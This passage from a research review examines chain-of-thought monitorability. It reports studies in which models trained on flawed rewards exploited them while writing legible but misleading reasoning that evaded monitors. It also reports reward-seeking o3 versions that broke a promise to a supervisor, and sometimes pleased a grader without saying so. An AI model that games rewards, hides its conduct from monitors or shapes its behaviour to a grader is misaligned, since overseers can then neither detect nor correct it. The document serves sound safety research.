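The second cause follows from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. The method behind DeepSeek-R1 gives every token in a solution the same credit, whether it belongs to the reasoning or the answer. Suppose outputs earn the reward 70% of the time after safe-looking reasoning and 40% of the time after franker reasoning. Training will then make safe-looking reasoning more common, even though no grader reads the reasoning. The paper introduces two mitigations for these causes and reports a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with ordinary training.

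The output does not even need a monitor. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks with flawed rewards. In a coding task, the model earned full reward for passing two visible tests, even if its code failed a hidden third one. In a maths task, any negative number earned the reward, as did the right answer. The last task was to translate theorems into the proof-checking language Lean, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, however empty.

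On the maths and Lean tasks, the task reward alone made the reasoning misleading. The models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning and then gave an output that exploited the flaw, and a monitor's accuracy fell sharply. Rewarding the models for the monitor's approval made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. These results cast doubt on the idea that training on outcomes doesn't affect the reasoning text. A separate study by Hadida and colleagues, cited in later work by Anwar and colleagues, found that misleading reasoning learned from training on outputs can carry over to new tasks.

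Developers can add indirect pressure in other ways. OpenAI used its monitor's flags to decide which flaws in its training tasks to fix. Baker and colleagues point out that tricks that the monitor misses still work, so training may gradually favour them. They had seen no evidence of this. They also name penalties for long reasoning as a possible risk.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

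All of these experiments reward the model for appearing to behave well. A developer could instead reward it for reasoning that helps an overseer, whether or not the conduct is good. The most direct way is to reward the model when a monitor reaches the correct verdict, as MacDermott, Wei and colleagues did in *Reasoning Under Pressure* (2025). Anwar and colleagues report that the gains were limited and inconsistent, possibly because a single right-or-wrong signal gives little information about how the reasoning should change. Outcome labels have the same weakness when a long solution contains one mistake. The developer must also know which outputs were really bad to use this approach.

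Anwar and colleagues propose a reward that needs neither labels nor a monitor. It is based on mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, in this case how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the question already does. For each question $x$, the model writes $n$ solutions, each with reasoning $z_i$ and an output $o_i$ of $|o_i|$ tokens. The score for solution $i$ is

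$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

where $\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)$ is the probability that the model would produce output $i$ after reasoning $k$. The score is high when the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other solutions' reasoning.

Suppose there are four solutions, and the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the part in brackets is ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four, the score would be zero, so reasoning that would fit any output gets no reward, even if it reads well.

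The paper proves that monitoring requires informative reasoning, but informative reasoning is not sufficient. A chain of thought might show that a program will use a loop but not whether the program will fail the hidden test. The monitor might also be unable to interpret the information.

On the coding task, a model that also received this reward gradually stopped exploiting the flaw, even though its reward still included the monitor's approval. On the maths task, it never exploited the flaw. On the Lean task, it exploited the flaw less often but did not stop. The monitor's accuracy stayed high on the first two tasks, close to its accuracy when the researchers used true labels to reward correct verdicts. Direct rewards look better in this comparison than in MacDermott and colleagues' results.

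A language model also rated the finished models' reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely it accounts for the output.

| Task | Task reward only | Plus monitor's approval | Plus monitor's approval and informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.81 | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| Maths | 2.13 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Lean | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.47 |

These ratings deserve some suspicion. Adding the monitor's approval raised coverage on the coding and maths tasks, so the reasoning looked more complete, but the monitor became less accurate. Legibility ratings were above 3.9 for every model, including those that had learned to exploit the flaws. Both ratings seem to at least partly reflect how plausible the reasoning sounds, so the monitor's accuracy is better evidence of how well the reasoning reveals the model's conduct.

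A model might also learn to earn the informativeness reward through shortcuts, such as repeating its answer in its reasoning. To check, Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions and told it in some runs what would be rewarded. The share of chains of thought that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1% when the prompt explained that predictable answers earned reward. It was 26.0% when the prompt described the formula and how to game it. A judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of cases, and the researchers conclude that current models do not generally exploit it. However, the rise to 55.1% suggests that the reward is easier to influence than the judge's 1% figure would indicate.

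### Limiting new meanings

High mutual information does not guarantee that people can understand the text. The system that classified handwritten digits from a single pixel would score well on this measure, because the position of the pixel revealed the answer. Similarly, a language model could come to use ordinary phrases in a way that predicted its outputs but that a monitor could not understand.

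Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a limit to discourage this. They compare the model with a copy from before the training and restrict how far the probabilities of different outputs can move after a given piece of reasoning. If a passage usually led to correct code before, the training penalises the model for making it lead to something else, but the model can still write different passages. The method also concentrates on the least informative solutions, so the model can't raise its score just by improving reasoning that was already clear.

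The researchers designed this as a separate training stage with no reward for the task. To test it, they first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the coding task until it often wrote faulty code that a monitor did not detect. This code passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

| Model | Faulty solutions | Correct solutions | Faulty solutions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
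| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informativeness reward without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Informativeness reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Detection rose from 1.4% to 37.4% with the limit, and false alarms stayed rare. Without it, the monitor caught more faulty solutions but raised a false alarm on a fifth of the others. The remaining solutions in each row, about 69% of the total without the limit and 25% with it, failed the visible tests too. The limit therefore also kept the model from losing much of its ability to write code.

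The monitor still missed more than 60% of the faulty solutions. Most of the improvement in safety came from the model writing fewer of them. The number of undetected faulty solutions per 100 fell from about 85 to 17, and it would have fallen to about 26 even if detection had not improved. Anwar and colleagues traced the change in behaviour to the model's reasoning. The model had mostly begun to write passages that would have led it to correct code even before the new training, and what it did after a given passage had hardly changed.

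They got similar results with a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects. The share of defect cases in which it denied the problem fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor's detection of the remaining denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The training can also partly undo the effects of shortening a model's reasoning. For one shortened model, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

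The method helped less with models whose reasoning had not been deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, a small monitor became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether the response would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 10 points.

There is less evidence that answers came to depend more on the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that clearly changed the probability of the model's final answer. On science questions, the share of chains of thought with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error. The average length also grew from 71 sentences to 115, which gave each chain more chances to contain such a passage. Hase and Potts's training for faithfulness was also limited, since it worked best on hints like those used in training. Both projects show that a reward can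 improve what reasoning reveals, at least in controlled tests. Nobody has yet shown that such gains last through long reinforcement learning on other goals.

### Laboratory policy and its lapses

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider how each decision affects monitorability. OpenAI has a practical reason to do so. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic relied on monitorability less, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Even so, both companies have accidentally exposed reasoning to their graders.

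Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* summarises Anthropic's disclosures. A technical error gave the reward function access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A different error had already exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of training. The reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

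Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random examples of what the grader received would probably have revealed the larger error. A random sample of 100 would miss an error that affected 8% of examples only about once in 4,000 tries ($0.92^{100}$), but it would almost always miss one that affected one episode in 10,000. For rare errors, Redwood suggests altering the reasoning in stored examples and seeing whether the reward changes.

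That article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect when graders see a model's reasoning, ran it on past training, and found that some graders had seen the reasoning of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's case that this exposure did little damage. OpenAI reported that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that a general monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also retrained one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, and did not find a difference in that monitorability score.

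Redwood mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. It still worried that the training might have suppressed rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those episodes, and the grader had marked it down each time, that would be only 15 episodes in every million. This is too few to move an average score, but perhaps enough to teach the model not to mention the goal. Redwood gave roughly a 3% chance that the training had suppressed evidence of this kind. In OpenAI's experiments, grading reasoning more than this did not change other features of the text, but Redwood cautioned that different features may change at different speeds.

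Redwood also doubts that accidents are the main problem. Training on outputs, or training a new model on text from older ones, could affect the reasoning more. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that training on outputs explains this better than the accidents do.

Models are also gaining more control over their reasoning text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little of this control, and described the limitation as reassuring. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Improvements in pretraining and some design changes also help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect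 proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model that can predict how it will be graded can score well without sharing the grader's aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

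Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models came from two stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

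| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In both conditions, the late model usually did what the documents said the grader wanted and the opposite of what they said the company's leaders wanted. Even its honesty in the second condition seems to have depended on believing that honesty would be rewarded.

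On coding tasks with harmless choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use, later models also tended to side more with the grader. When the documents instead set users against the company, the models' behaviour changed little over the run. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 33 points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

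Monitoring would reveal only some of this. In the researchers' tests of reward-seeking, the two o3 models mentioned a grader in 30–32% of cases and acted to please one in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of cases they acted to please a grader without mentioning it. These were intermediate versions of one model, so the percentages may not apply to released systems. The results matter for process supervision mainly because a model may respond to a penalty by learning what a particular grader dislikes, and then behave differently when it believes that grader is absent.

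### More pressure than imitation

Research on explanations predicted that rewarding reasoning that looks good would first make it more plausible. Baker and colleagues' penalty had this effect, and Anwar and colleagues' results suggest the same, since their misbehaving models wrote almost perfectly legible reasoning. The prediction did not cover cases where the answer depends on the reasoning text. These experiments barely test that exception, because a model can edit a test or return a negative number without much reasoning.

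The robustness studies predicted that graders would remove the faults they could identify and leave others. Baker and colleagues' monitor easily identified cheating at first, yet penalising it left much of the cheating in place. Chen and colleagues had more success penalising an extractor for selecting irrelevant text, because their predictor saw only what the extractor selected, whereas Baker and colleagues' coding model could change its reasoning and still edit the tests. A grader may therefore fail to remove a fault it can identify if the reward depends on how the model describes its conduct rather than on the conduct itself.

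None of the studies on human rationales increased the pressure on a model's text until the model began to exploit its grader, and a model that imitates human explanations has no grader to exploit. The studies also used far less data. Zaidan and colleagues' classifier learned from at most 1,800 reviews, while Redwood estimates that if OpenAI's training run used ten trillion tokens, even a 1% effect on the affected grader could have influenced 1.5 billion of those tokens. The classifier also could not represent what its annotators approved of and pursue it on other tasks, as the late o3 model appeared to do with its grader.

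The closest older parallel is the extractor that learned to signal answers through its choice of words, but its predictor learned to read those signals and did not oversee the extractor. Zaidan and Eisner encountered a mild form of excessive pressure when their highlights began to overwhelm the labels. They noticed because accuracy fell, and they gave the highlights less weight. A developer who penalises reasoning similarly needs a measure of misconduct that does not come from the reasoning.
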